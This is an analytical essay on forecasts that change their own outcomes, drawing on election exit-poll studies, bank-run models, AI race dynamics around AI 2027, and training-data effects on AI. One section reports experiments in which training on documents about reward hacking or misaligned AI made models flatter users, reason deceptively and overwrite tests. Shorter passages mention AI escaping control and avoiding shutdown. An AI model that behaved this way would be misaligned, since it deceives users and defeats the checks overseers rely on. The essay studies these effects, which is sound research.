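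Westwood and colleagues suggest that forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning may have hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016. Forecasters gave her a 70% to 99% chance, and she lost Michigan by 0.2 points and Wisconsin by 0.8. But in their experiment, they found no sign that being ahead reduced voting more than being behind did, and an equal drop in votes on both sides doesn't change the winner. Their argument therefore depends on Democrats having seen or believed the forecasts more than Republicans did. They do show that the websites publishing these forecasts had left-leaning audiences.

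Gelman's article describes the dispute over these experiments. The election forecaster Nate Silver objected that participants had been underconfident, not overconfident. He was right about the probabilities, since people shown 87% gave an average estimate of about 70%. But the same people greatly overestimated the margin of victory, and in the game it was the probabilities that reduced voting.

Another critic, Oleg Urminsky, had found the same difference between the two formats in research with Lucy Shen, but no significant effect on people's intention to vote across four studies with 854 participants. He also noted that the formats give very different impressions only when one side is far ahead, and then a few missing votes won't change the result. Westwood's team replied that 93% of people in their survey had said they would vote, which left little room to detect a drop, whereas their game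 made voting cost something. Gelman thought Urminsky's result was too noisy to settle the matter and did not know whether win probabilities could swing an election. His uncertainty seems fair, because a $1 game is very different from a presidential election.

### Voters who knew the result before they voted

A 2005 voting reform in France created something close to a real experiment. Before the reform, many people in France's Caribbean and Pacific territories west of the mainland were still voting when television announced the winner of the presidential election. The reform moved their vote to Saturday, a day before the mainland's. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) compared these territories with those to the east, which had always voted without knowing the result.

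| Average turnout in presidential elections | 2002 | 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western territories | 46% | 65% | +19 points |
| Eastern territories | 55% | 64% | +9 points |

From this comparison, the team estimated that knowing the result had lowered turnout by about 11 points, slightly more than the rounded averages imply. Other versions of the analysis gave estimates from 6 to 18 points. The team found no significant change in parliamentary elections, where each territory elects its own representatives, so the mainland result doesn't decide the local contest. That makes it less likely that people in the west had become more inclined to vote in general.

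Morton and colleagues also reported a bandwagon effect, but on much weaker evidence. Before the reform, each extra point of the winner's lead on the mainland went with about 1.2 extra points in the west. After the reform, each extra point on the mainland went with a lead about four points smaller in the west. The second figure relies on only four mainland results, from two elections with two rounds each, and may reflect peculiarities of those contests. Morton and colleagues also couldn't tell from the data whether voters had switched to the winner or the loser's supporters had stayed at home.

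A later French study found much smaller effects. Belgian and Swiss media often publish French exit polls before voting ends. *Exit Polls and Voter Turnout in the 2017 French Elections* (Grillo and Raiber, 2024) estimated that these leaks lowered turnout by 1.1 points in the 2017 run-off, with a larger drop near the Belgian border. It also found signs of an underdog effect that may have cut the winning margin by up to one point. An earlier version under the same title put the drop in turnout at 3 to 4 points, but reported similar trends in previous elections. The lower figure comes from a comparison with 2022, so the estimate depends heavily on which election is the baseline.

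The two French results are compatible. In the western territories, most voters probably knew who had won, and the result was almost never in doubt. The 2017 leaks came from foreign media partway through the day, when many people had already voted.

In Brazil's 2018 presidential election, faulty fingerprint readers caused delays, so some people voted after officials had begun announcing results. Lammers and colleagues cite a study of these delays as particularly strong evidence for a bandwagon effect. In the run-off, the front-runner, Jair Bolsonaro, did almost 12 points better on the voting machines that closed late. Blank and spoiled ballots barely changed, which suggests that voters switched candidates rather than becoming discouraged and casting invalid votes.

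A shift of 12 points is suspiciously large, though, because it applies to all the votes on those machines, and only the last people in the queue could have known the results. Without the shift, Bolsonaro would have had about 49% there. To raise his share by 12 points, the people who voted after the announcement would have had to make up nearly a quarter of each machine's voters, even if they all chose him. Some of the gap probably reflects other differences between the places with long delays and the rest.

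In India, by contrast, Chatterjee and Kamal (2019) concluded that published exit polls had been helping the losing candidates. Many Indian states vote in several phases, and since February 2010 the law has banned publishing exit polls until the last phase is over. Their paper, *Voting for the Underdog or Jumping on the Bandwagon?*, compared these states with those that vote on a single day, where exit polls come too late to affect the vote. After the ban, the winning candidate's vote share rose by about 3 points in state elections and 3.5 in national ones.

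The evidence for that conclusion is thin. In the state elections, Bihar was the only state with several phases, so anything unusual about its 2010 election would look like an effect of the ban. The estimated effect there was only 0.7 points before the researchers adjusted for population, literacy and other differences. Of the five national elections, only the one in 2014 came after the ban, when Narendra Modi's party swept to power. The extra votes came mostly from candidates in third place or lower, while the runner-up's share hardly changed, so if voters were rallying to an underdog, it was not the one with a chance of winning.

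### Britain's fortnight-long elections

Until 1918, British constituencies voted on different days over two weeks or more, and newspapers reported each day's results the next morning. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* covers eight of these elections. Most campaigning stopped once voting began, so later voters learned little new except how earlier ones had voted.

Late-voting constituencies may differ from early-voting ones in many ways, so the study compares each constituency with itself across elections, using the fact that the order of voting changed somewhat from one to the next. A constituency that voted on the first day of one election and the eighth day of the next swung an extra 1.65 points towards the national winner. That swing adds 1.65 points to one party and takes the same from the other, so the gap between them changes by 3.3 points. Almost a tenth of constituencies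 had majorities smaller than that.

The bandwagon peaked around the eighth day and had disappeared by about the fifteenth. This was partly because remote seats tended to vote later and reacted less. The effect in Wales and Scotland was less than half as strong as in England. But the bandwagon still faded over time when the researchers controlled for distance from London. They explain this with a model much like Cukierman's, in which uninformed voters first treat an early lead as a sign of competence. If many people then switch to the leader, the next day's voters realise how many others had been as unsure as they were. They then see the early lead as weaker evidence of competence, and some switch back.

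This is the most careful of the bandwagon studies, but its result comes from pooling the elections. When the researchers analyzed each election separately, more than half of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Just after polling began in 1886, one of the years with the strongest early swing, the veteran Liberal John Bright publicly accused his party's leader, Gladstone, of deceiving voters, so at least some of that year's swing may have been unrelated to early results.

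Because the reaction rose and then fell, a forecaster who measured it in the first week and assumed it would continue would have overestimated it in the second.

### Why the findings conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from looking only at totals, which can hide how many voters moved because opposite reactions cancel. In the Polish survey, 22% of those who had favoured a trailing party moved to a leading one, and 14% of those who had favoured a leading party moved to a trailing one. About 17% of voters crossed between the two groups, yet the leading parties' combined share fell only from 64.1% to 62.8%. A forecaster predicting vote share needs only the net effect, but that effect can change from one election to the next with the mix of voters.

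The studies also measure reactions to different kinds of poll. An early poll leaves the outcome open, while an exit poll released after most people have voted makes it nearly certain. That may be why the largest and best-supported effect is the drop in turnout in the French territories, where voting could no longer change much. The effects on vote shares are mostly smaller, and their direction varies. A forecaster preparing an ordinary pre-election poll could reasonably assume that it would shift vote shares by a percentage point or two at most, but couldn't be sure in which direction.

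### A candidate on 52%

Suppose that a candidate would get 52% of the vote if nobody published a poll, and that each point of published lead over 50 moves the vote by 0.1 point. R(p) is now a vote share in per cent. With a bandwagon effect,

R(p) = 52 + 0.1(p − 50).

Setting R(p) = p gives 0.9p = 47, so the self-consistent forecast is 52.2%. With an underdog effect, the plus sign becomes a minus, so 1.1p = 57 and the self-consistent forecast is 51.8%.

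A pollster who ignores the reaction and publishes 52% will be wrong by 0.2 points either way. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points from sampling alone, and Westwood and colleagues cite research showing that a poll's total error is often about twice the sampling error. The pollster would have to interview about 240,000 people to get the sampling margin down to 0.2 points, so they can safely ignore a reaction this weak. The reaction would shift the self-consistent forecast by three points, to 55%, only if each published point of lead moved the vote by 0.6 points.

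This also makes it hard to learn about the reaction from ordinary polls. If a candidate polls at 52% and gets 52.2% of the vote, nobody can tell whether the difference came from a bandwagon effect or from who happened to be interviewed. Researchers have to rely on unusual events like the French reform.

### Naming the winner of a near tie

Small errors matter far more when a forecaster has to name the winner. An error of 0.2 points in a vote share is trivial, but it can make the forecaster pick the wrong winner if the candidates are within 0.2 points of 50%.

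The problem is worse if voters react to who is predicted to win rather than to the size of the predicted lead. Suppose candidate A would get 50.1% with no forecast, and an underdog effect takes 0.3 points from whichever candidate is predicted to win.

- If the forecaster names A, A gets 49.8% and loses.
- If the forecaster names B, A gets 50.4% and wins.

Both calls are wrong. A forecaster who publishes a vote share of 50.1% for A does much better, even if voters treat this as naming A. A then gets 49.8%, so the forecast is off by only 0.3 points, although it still puts the wrong candidate ahead.

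With a bandwagon effect of the same size, either forecast would be correct. Predicting a win for A would give A 50.4% of the vote, while predicting a win for B would give A 49.8%, so B would win. The forecaster would always be right in such races, but only because the forecast decided the winner.

If voters respond only to the size of the lead, as in the 52% example, this problem disappears. The underdog effect then reduces A's share from 50.1% to about 50.09%, and A still wins. Sampling error would still make the race hard to call. A poll of 1,000 people that put A on 50.1% would predict the winner little better than a coin toss.

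Publishing a chance of winning avoids having to name a winner outright, but a small change in the forecast vote share still produces a much larger change in that chance. Gelman calculates that a forecast vote share of 52%, with a standard error of two points, implies an 84% chance of winning. Moving the share up or down by 0.2 points would change that chance to about 86% or 82%. As the experiments showed, readers may also react more strongly to the chance of winning, which looks larger than the vote share.

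### From voters to governments and AI companies

The election results are a poor guide to how large the reaction to a forecast of AI catastrophe would be. A vote share combines millions of small decisions, so it usually changes gradually, whereas a single government or company could change the risk from AI by many percentage points at once, as in the threshold example.

Readers could also react much more strongly to a warning than to a poll, since a warning is usually meant to produce a reaction. Ignoring the reaction made the forecast wrong by 0.2 points in the 52% example, and by 14 points in the earlier example where the risk was 40% without a warning.

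Large traders who follow forecasts closely sometimes react within minutes. On the night of the 2018 US midterm elections, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight briefly and mistakenly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. Westwood and colleagues report that betting odds on a Republican victory then rose above 50%, and US government bond yields briefly rose by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point. But a ministry can discuss a warning for years without the financial pressure to act quickly that traders face.

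Elections also offer repetition and comparison groups. The British researchers needed eight elections to find a bandwagon effect of less than two points, and the French researchers needed territories that had voted without knowing the result. Researchers studying AI catastrophe have no such series of events, and no comparison group of governments that face the same AI systems but have never read the warnings. Comparing countries that paid attention with countries that didn't would help only a little, because one country's AI could kill people in all of them.

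Finally, an election result arrives within days, so researchers can see how far the vote moved. Nobody observes the probability of a catastrophe. At best, researchers can measure what people did after a forecast, such as passing a law or delaying a project, and then estimate how much that reduced the risk. Election studies don't need this second step because the votes are both the reaction and the outcome.

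The findings about how people read forecasts may carry over better. Readers of AI forecasts could also misjudge what a probability implies, or do less when the outcome looks settled. In the voting game, people voted less when their team seemed almost sure to win or almost sure to lose. Precautions might likewise seem unnecessary if the published risk of catastrophe is very low, and hopeless if it is very high. The comparison is still loose, because a player who gave up on a round risked only $2, while a government that gave up on preventing a catastrophe would risk its own population.

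## When a warning raises the danger: bank runs, races and training text

In most of the examples so far, publishing a higher risk estimate led people to reduce the actual risk. Readers can also react in ways that increase it, and the oldest example analyzed in detail is a bank run.

### Merton's bank

In Merton's essay, the fictitious Last National Bank is thriving in 1932 and holds much of its money in assets that it can quickly turn into cash. One Wednesday its president notices two dozen factory workers queuing at the tellers' windows, although they aren't paid until Saturday. Depositors have heard a false rumour that the bank is insolvent. The queues grow through Thursday as people try to rescue their savings, and the bank fails. Merton adds that it would have survived for many years without the rumour.

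Merton used the story to illustrate a principle from the sociologist W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." The bank's stability depended partly on its depositors' belief in it, so a forecast of failure affected whether it would fail. Merton thought the parable helped explain what happened to hundreds of real banks in the 1930s, but a parable can't show how many of those banks were sound before the runs began.

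Economists later showed that a bank run doesn't require anyone to be foolish, or even misinformed. In this account, by contrast, the depositors look foolish because they destroy a good bank by believing something false.

### Why sensible depositors run

The standard model comes from a 1983 paper by the economists Diamond and Dybvig, *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*. Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, works through it with numbers:

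1. A hundred people have $1 each. Twenty-five of them will need their money early and 75 can wait, but at the start nobody knows which group they will be in.
2. The available investment pays $2 per dollar if the owner holds it to the end, but only $1 if the owner sells early.
3. A bank collects the $100, invests it, and promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early. Those who wait share whatever is left.
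4. If only the 25 withdraw early, the bank sells $32 of its investments to pay them. The remaining $68 doubles to $136, so each of the 75 who waited gets about $1.81.

People who invest alone get $1 if they need cash early or $2 if they can wait, which is slightly more on average than the bank's $1.28 or $1.81. They may still prefer the bank because its higher early payout insures them against needing cash early.

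The weakness is that the bank has promised $1.28 on demand to 100 people, and it can raise only $100 by selling everything early. It is solvent, because its investments will be worth enough if it can hold them, but it can't pay everyone today. Money and Banking's *Bank Runs and Panics* points out that paying people in full in the order they arrive rewards those who come first. What a patient depositor gets by waiting depends on how many others withdraw:

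| Depositors who withdraw early | Payment for withdrawing early | Payment for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $1.28 | $1.81 |
| 50 | $1.28 | $1.44 |
| 56 | $1.28 | $1.29 |
| 57 | $1.28 | $1.26 |
| 70 | $1.28 | $0.69 |
| 79 or more | $1.28 until the money runs out | nothing |

A depositor who can wait should therefore do so if they expect 56 or fewer withdrawals, and withdraw if they expect 57 or more. If all the patient depositors expect 25 withdrawals, they all wait, and only the 25 who can't wait withdraw. If they all expect everyone to withdraw, everyone does. The bank's investments are identical in both cases. Calm and panic are both *Nash equilibria*, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own decision.

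Suppose a newspaper now publishes a forecast of the number of withdrawals, and every depositor believes it. Any forecast from 25 to 56 produces 25 withdrawals, and any forecast of 57 or more produces 100, so only forecasts of 25 and 100 come true. Diamond notes that even a forecast of 99 is wrong, because the last depositor will see it and withdraw too.

A small change in expectations doesn't start a bank run. If depositors expect 27 withdrawals instead of 25, the patient ones still wait. A run starts only when nearly everyone's expectations change a lot, which takes a signal that nearly everyone sees and knows that others have seen. Diamond's example is a newspaper story that the bank is doing badly. Even if many readers knew the story was inaccurate, it could start a run that closes the bank, because they might expect other people to act on it. The same warning given privately to one patient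 depositor would add only one withdrawal.

Diamond and Dybvig stress that a bank run itself causes economic damage, because the bank has to call in loans and its borrowers have to interrupt their work. They also show why government deposit insurance can help. If the government guarantees deposits, depositors can safely wait whatever others do, so a forecast of panic no longer gives them a reason to withdraw. A forecaster can't achieve this by picking a better number, because someone has to change how depositors respond to forecasts.

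Accurate forecasts exist in this model even though the number of withdrawals jumps from 25 to 100. In the earlier example of a government that acts above 20%, a jump left no accurate forecast because the government's action made the risk jump down, whereas panic makes withdrawals jump up. If R(p) never falls as p rises, at least one self-consistent forecast exists, however many jumps R has. This is a simple case of a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski. The proof starts with all the forecasts that are too low or exactly right, so that R(p) ≥ p, which include zero. Let p* be their upper limit.

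1. Every such forecast p is no higher than p*, and R never falls, so R(p*) ≥ R(p) ≥ p. Since R(p*) is at least as high as all of these forecasts, it is at least as high as their upper limit, p*.
2. Because R(p*) ≥ p* and R never falls, R(R(p*)) ≥ R(p*). So R(p*) is itself a forecast that is too low or exactly right, and it can't exceed p*.
3. R(p*) is therefore equal to p*.

A forecaster whose warnings only ever make things worse can thus always find an accurate number. The difficulty is that there may be several.

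### Do published warnings start real runs?

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 looks a lot like Diamond's newspaper story. On March 8 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed to raise capital. According to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure, customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10. Regulators closed the bank that morning. More than 90% of its deposits were uninsured, so most of the money was at risk if depositors waited. On March 12 the government guaranteed all the deposits.

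It is an imperfect example of a self-fulfilling forecast, though. Rising interest rates had already cut the value of the bank's bonds by billions of dollars, so depositors had good reason to doubt its soundness. The warning was also an announcement of a loss the bank had already made, rather than an outsider's prediction. The speed of the run fits the model, but nobody can say whether the bank would have survived without the run.

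US regulators had published bad news about much larger banks in May 2009 without starting a run. Their stress tests, which estimated how much each bank would lose in a severe recession, showed that ten of the 19 largest banks needed about $75 billion of extra capital between them. The Treasury had already promised to supply any capital that the banks couldn't raise privately, so readers who learned the size of the shortfall also knew who would cover it.

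Two episodes can't establish a rule, and these banks differed in many other ways, including how much of their funding came from uninsured depositors. But both outcomes match the model's predictions. A published weakness is dangerous when readers can protect themselves by leaving first, and much less dangerous when someone credible has promised to cover the loss. No institution can offer such a guarantee against an AI catastrophe.

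### Three accurate forecasts for one bank

The withdrawal model has two self-consistent forecasts. A smoother response to a published probability can have three. Suppose that a bank has a 2% chance of failing if the published chance is below 10%, because depositors ignore such a low figure. Above 10%, more and more of them withdraw, and the true chance rises in a straight line until it reaches 90% at a published forecast of 50%. It stays at 90% for any higher forecast. Between 10% and 50%, with both figures in per cent,

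R(p) = 2 + 2.2(p − 10).

Setting R(p) = p on this stretch gives 1.2p = 20, so p is about 16.7%. Forecasts of 2% and 90% are also accurate, the first because it leaves depositors calm and the second because it frightens them.

| Published forecast | True chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2% |
| 15% | 13% |
| 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 18% | 19.6% |
| 25% | 35% |
| 40% | 68% |
| 90% | 90% |

The middle forecast is unstable because the slope there is 2.2, so each correction more than doubles the error. A forecaster who starts at 15% and keeps correcting gets 13%, then 8.6%, then 2%. One who starts at 18% gets about 20%, 23%, 31%, 48% and 85%, and ends at 90%. Two analysts who start three points apart and correct carefully for the public's reaction can therefore reach accurate forecasts that are 88 points apart.

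A forecaster can't use accuracy to decide which number to publish. If a hundred similar banks each received a forecast of a 90% chance of failure, about 90 would fail, and the forecaster's calibration would look excellent even if the forecasts had ruined dozens of sound banks. King and Mertens, who study the ethics of prediction, observe that self-fulfilling prophecies "prompt no error signals".

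The forecaster's choice among the three numbers determines how likely the bank is to fail, and 2% is the sensible choice. That forecast is both true and harmless, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose between honesty and prevention, as they had to when a warning reduced the danger.

Publishing the reassuring number works only if people believe it. If depositors suspect that officials always say 2%, they may act as though the real figure were 20%, and the chance of failure would be 24%. The forecaster also has to be sure that the bank is sound. If it had large hidden losses, its chance of failure would be high even with calm depositors, and 2% would be false. An official who wants to prevent a panic has a motive to overlook such losses.

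### Forecasts that make rivals race

AI laboratories could face a choice like the depositors'. Suppose each would spend an extra year on safety testing if it expected its rivals to do the same, but would skip the testing if it expected them to rush. A forecast that they will all rush would then come true if they all believed it, and so would a forecast that they will all test. Merton described the same pattern between countries. Two governments that believe war is "inevitable" answer each other's defensive preparations with more of their own, and the growing stockpiles of arms help cause the war.

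The comparison holds only if the laboratories would prefer to be careful when their rivals are. A patient depositor has no reason to withdraw when other depositors leave their money in the bank. But a company might want to rush ahead of careful competitors to win the market, and it would then race whatever anyone forecast. Forecasts influence undecided companies and governments most.

The best-known dispute about this concerns *AI 2027*, in which a race with China drives events. Soon after it appeared, Saffron Huang, who researches AI's effects on society at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately was "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". She expanded on her criticism in *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a conversation with Jessica of the online magazine *Reboot*. Huang argued that a smooth, detailed story by people with strong forecasting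 credentials makes its ending look unavoidable, and that *AI 2027* didn't show readers where their own decisions could change the ending. *Hyperstition*, an essay about the dispute, quotes her as saying that the team's actions "make it more likely to come to pass."

Huang's complaint involves two reactions. Some readers may lose hope and stop trying to prevent the outcome. She mentioned a friend in AI safety who had found the scenario depressing. Others may become excited and help bring the outcome about. Her example was venture capital, where investors fund whatever has the most hype and their money then helps it win the market.

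A forecast that makes people lose hope raises the risk only if it stops some who would otherwise have acted, and only if their efforts would have mattered more than those of the people it alarms into acting. One friend's reaction is little evidence of which group matters more. Jessica suggested that the median reader might respond more usefully by writing to a member of Congress.

Kokotajlo and colleagues had anticipated the charge in their fourth footnote. They acknowledged that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy, but wrote, "We emphatically are not doing this". They hoped that the events they described would not happen. This addresses their motives, but Huang's accusation was mostly about effects, and R(p) depends on what readers do, regardless of the forecaster's intent.

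Kokotajlo did address the effects when he replied directly to Huang. As she recounts it, he didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, but he also didn't expect to have that much influence. He said the team would offer a positive vision and policy recommendations later, which would make more sense once people understood where events were heading by default. He also preferred a broad public conversation to relying on a few powerful people. Huang thought he underrated his influence, and asked why the team hadn't waited to publish the forecast and the recommendations together.

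Kokotajlo gave a similar answer in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview with him and Alexander. Patel asked whether it was good or bad that the president and the AI companies end up on the same side in the story. Kokotajlo said it was bad, but added, "This is an epistemic project." He said the team had plenty of opinions about policy but was trying to save them for later work.

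The claim of limited influence is fairly convincing for the companies, which didn't need a scenario to learn that AI might be worth racing for. As *AI 2027* itself notes, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all already predicted human-level AI within five years, and OpenAI had said it was aiming for superintelligence.

It is less convincing for the public and governments. Alexander told Patel that the team was doing "pretty deliberate publicity". They must have expected that to influence people, although the influence could have been in the direction they wanted.

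The scenario also describes how an alarming message can speed up AI development. Kokotajlo told Patel that in the story the leading company frightens the president with demonstrations of what its AI could do, then uses his alarm to lobby for less red tape. He also said that the United States couldn't slow down alone and let China take the lead, and that an all-out race would probably end with people losing control of their AI systems. A reader who remembers only the point about China will want the United States to go faster.

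In May 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, who had read *AI 2027*, said he didn't know whether the United States could pause AI development in an emergency, because China might not pause too. But US officials had treated new technology as a race with China for years, so it would be unfair to blame the scenario for his answer. He also treated a pause as an open question, which is closer to what the team hoped for.

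The promised recommendations came out in 2026 as a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the scenario "isn't another prediction" and calls it a road map. According to Rodriguez and Cox, it aims to replace a race with about a decade of slower, more transparent development. The plan largely answers Huang's complaint that readers couldn't see what to do, but it came more than a year after the forecast.

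Part of the disagreement may come from treating *AI 2027* as a single forecast. It predicts that very powerful AI will arrive soon, and it warns that such AI could be catastrophic. The chance of a catastrophe from early powerful AI is

chance that it arrives soon × chance of catastrophe if it does.

Suppose these are 40% and 25% without the forecast, so the risk is 10%. The forecast draws in money and raises the first figure to 50%. If it also persuades people to take precautions that cut the second figure to 15%, the risk falls to 7.5%. If the precautions cut it only to 22%, the risk rises to 11%. The forecast lowers the risk only if the second figure falls below 20%. In the favourable case, the forecast of early arrival is self-fulfilling and the forecast of catastrophe is self-defeating, so Huang and Kokotajlo could each be right about a different part of the scenario.

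Nobody has measured either change for *AI 2027*, and the evidence that forecasts like it speed up AI development is circumstantial. Investors do act on expectations, and governments do respond to rivals. But both were also watching AI systems improve, which would have encouraged a race even if nobody had published a forecast.

### Warnings as advertising

Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning that AI may kill everyone could attract investors. A warning that a bank may fail has the opposite effect, because it makes people withdraw their money. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, was responding to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher. Coxon had written that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio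 replied that a warning can be sincere and still work as marketing. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering selling shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. To justify such a price, they have to be selling something extraordinarily powerful, and a technology that could end civilisation should also be able to do ordinary office work.

This would make a forecast of catastrophe self-fulfilling if the warning convinced customers or investors that AI is more powerful than they had thought, they spent more on it as a result, the money brought dangerous systems closer, and the added danger outweighed any precautions the warning prompted. Serazio's argument is mainly about the first two steps.

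His main historical example is the open letter of March 2023, in which prominent researchers and executives called for a moratorium on more powerful AI systems. Hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed. But AI products improved greatly over those years and gained many users, so the money might have come without the letter. At most, the example shows that a prominent warning didn't scare investors away.

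Some of Serazio's other evidence counts against the idea that fear of extinction sells AI. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. If fear of extinction attracted ordinary customers, companies would probably use it in their commercials. Warnings of extinction may still impress investors, who care more about how powerful the technology could become. Serazio also describes AI as deeply unpopular, and warnings of catastrophe may be part of the reason. An unpopular industry has more trouble winning customers and avoiding regulation.

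This is the most speculative of the ways an AI warning might raise the danger. A direct test would show potential investors or customers the same AI product with and without a warning about catastrophe, and compare how much they were willing to pay. Even if they would pay more with the warning, the test would not show whether the extra money increased the danger more than the extra caution reduced it. Whether a warning helps a company's sales also has no bearing on whether it is true.

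### Warnings that AI systems learn from

Forecasts about AI can also affect AI systems directly. Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, on text, much of it from the internet, that includes predictions that AI systems will deceive people and seize power. A model learns from this text how writers expect an AI to behave, and might draw on those expectations when a developer later asks it to act as an AI assistant. If so, a forecast could help bring about what it predicts even if it persuades no human readers.

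This mechanism has the best experimental support, because researchers can change the text a model is trained on and keep everything else the same. In early 2025, Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic published *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task, for instance by rewriting the test a program is supposed to pass. The team wrote artificial documents that discussed the idea that Anthropic's model, Claude, tends to do this, but did not demonstrate how. Models trained on these documents flattered users more, reasoned more deceptively, and occasionally tried to overwrite the tests in coding tasks. Further training of the kind companies give their products removed the worst of this behaviour, though slight traces remained.

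In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues tested whether training text about AI systems affects how a model behaves. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying how much of the text discussed AI behaviour. Adding artificial documents about AI systems that work against human intentions made the models behave that way more often. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems cut the models' score for working against human intentions from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but didn't remove them.

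These results show that descriptions of AI can change how an AI behaves, but not that any published forecast has made a real system dangerous. The models were much smaller than today's leading ones, and the tests measured behaviour in artificial situations. The researchers also added large numbers of documents on one theme, whereas *AI 2027* is a single scenario, though a widely discussed one. As *Hyperstition* points out, models have already absorbed decades, perhaps centuries, of fiction about artificial minds that surpass their makers, so one more warning adds very little.

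The essay discusses keeping some writing away from AI systems, such as plans for shutting down an AI that has escaped control. People would have to store these plans on paper, away from cameras and microphones, which the essay describes as difficult. Keeping all gloomy predictions out of the training data is even less realistic if forecasters are to warn the public, since anything millions of people can read is likely to end up online.

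The 2026 experiment suggests an easier remedy, which is to add text about well-behaved AI to the training data. This produced the largest reported improvement. Developers choose what their models learn from, so they can do this without asking anyone to stop publishing warnings. It would change how models respond to warnings, much as deposit insurance changes how depositors respond to them. The remedy depends on every developer of a powerful model applying it, and on the effect carrying over to models far larger than those tested.

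## Measuring how far AI forecasts have moved people

If nobody reacted to forecasts of AI catastrophe, R(p) would equal q for every p, and a forecaster could publish a private estimate without correcting it. So it matters how much these forecasts have changed what people do. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, small studies and the order of events.

### What counts as an effect

The size of a forecast's audience is a poor guide to how much it changes behaviour, and only behaviour alters the risk. People can notice a forecast without changing their beliefs, or change their beliefs without acting differently. Suppose ten million people read a forecast, 5% of them become more worried, and 1% of those write to a legislator, producing 5,000 letters. If only 0.5% of readers had become more worried, the same audience would have produced 500.

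Events can also change people's minds about AI, which makes the effect of forecasts hard to isolate. Warnings about AI tend to spread when AI systems are visibly improving or have just done something alarming, and either would worry people even if nobody had published a forecast. Isolating the effect would require a comparison with a world that had the same incidents and progress but no forecasts, which nobody can observe. Researchers can still check what people say changed their minds, and whether the same forecast had any effect when it appeared earlier.

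When people explain why they changed their minds, though, they will probably give forecasts too little credit. Suppose an incident is five times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, it should raise a 1% estimate of the danger to about 5%, and a 10% estimate to about 36%. If earlier forecasts had already raised someone's estimate from 1% to 10%, they will truthfully say that the incident changed their mind, but without the forecasts they would have ended up at about 5%.

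### The reception of *AI 2027*

Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, discussed its reception in the August 2026 AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He put the amount of attention at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He said most of it was positive, and that some people who disagreed with the scenario still called it worth reading. He thought many readers had moved in the right direction, towards believing that "it could happen quickly". Lifland is not a neutral judge, and he mostly heard from people who cared enough to respond.

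He was also disappointed that the title made people focus on the year more than the team had anticipated, and that all the attention didn't lead to more good work building on the scenario. Some people wrote alternative scenarios, but he found them less exciting than he had hoped. Of the reactions, criticism had the clearest result. Two readers, Peter Johnson and a blogger called titotal, pointed out problems in the model behind the team's dates, and the team changed it, which improved the forecast but didn't make a catastrophe any less likely.

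Lifland also mentioned people who are now entering AI safety because of *AI 2027*, but he gave no count. This change in behaviour could matter a lot if some of them turn out to be good at the work. JD Vance is the best-documented reader among officials. His comments show that the scenario reached the top of the US government, but not that it changed a policy.

### Forecasters who argued for weeks

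The institute behind the LEAP panel has twice tested whether argument changes people's estimates of AI risk. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity, first alone and then in teams. Some were experts on the threats and others were *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record of predicting ordinary events. They could earn money by persuading one another.

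Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, cite a forecasting tournament that asked participants how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert said 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. The organisers reported that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

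One possible explanation was that the two camps hadn't engaged with each other properly, so the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and had them work on the question for eight weeks in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports what happened to the participants' estimates.

| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
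|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 AI experts | 11 AI experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |

Each group's forecast moved by a fifth of its starting figure, and many participants didn't attribute even that change to the arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the gap between the groups to their broader outlooks. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group reasoned from what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived.

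The groups also looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar body would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups on average.

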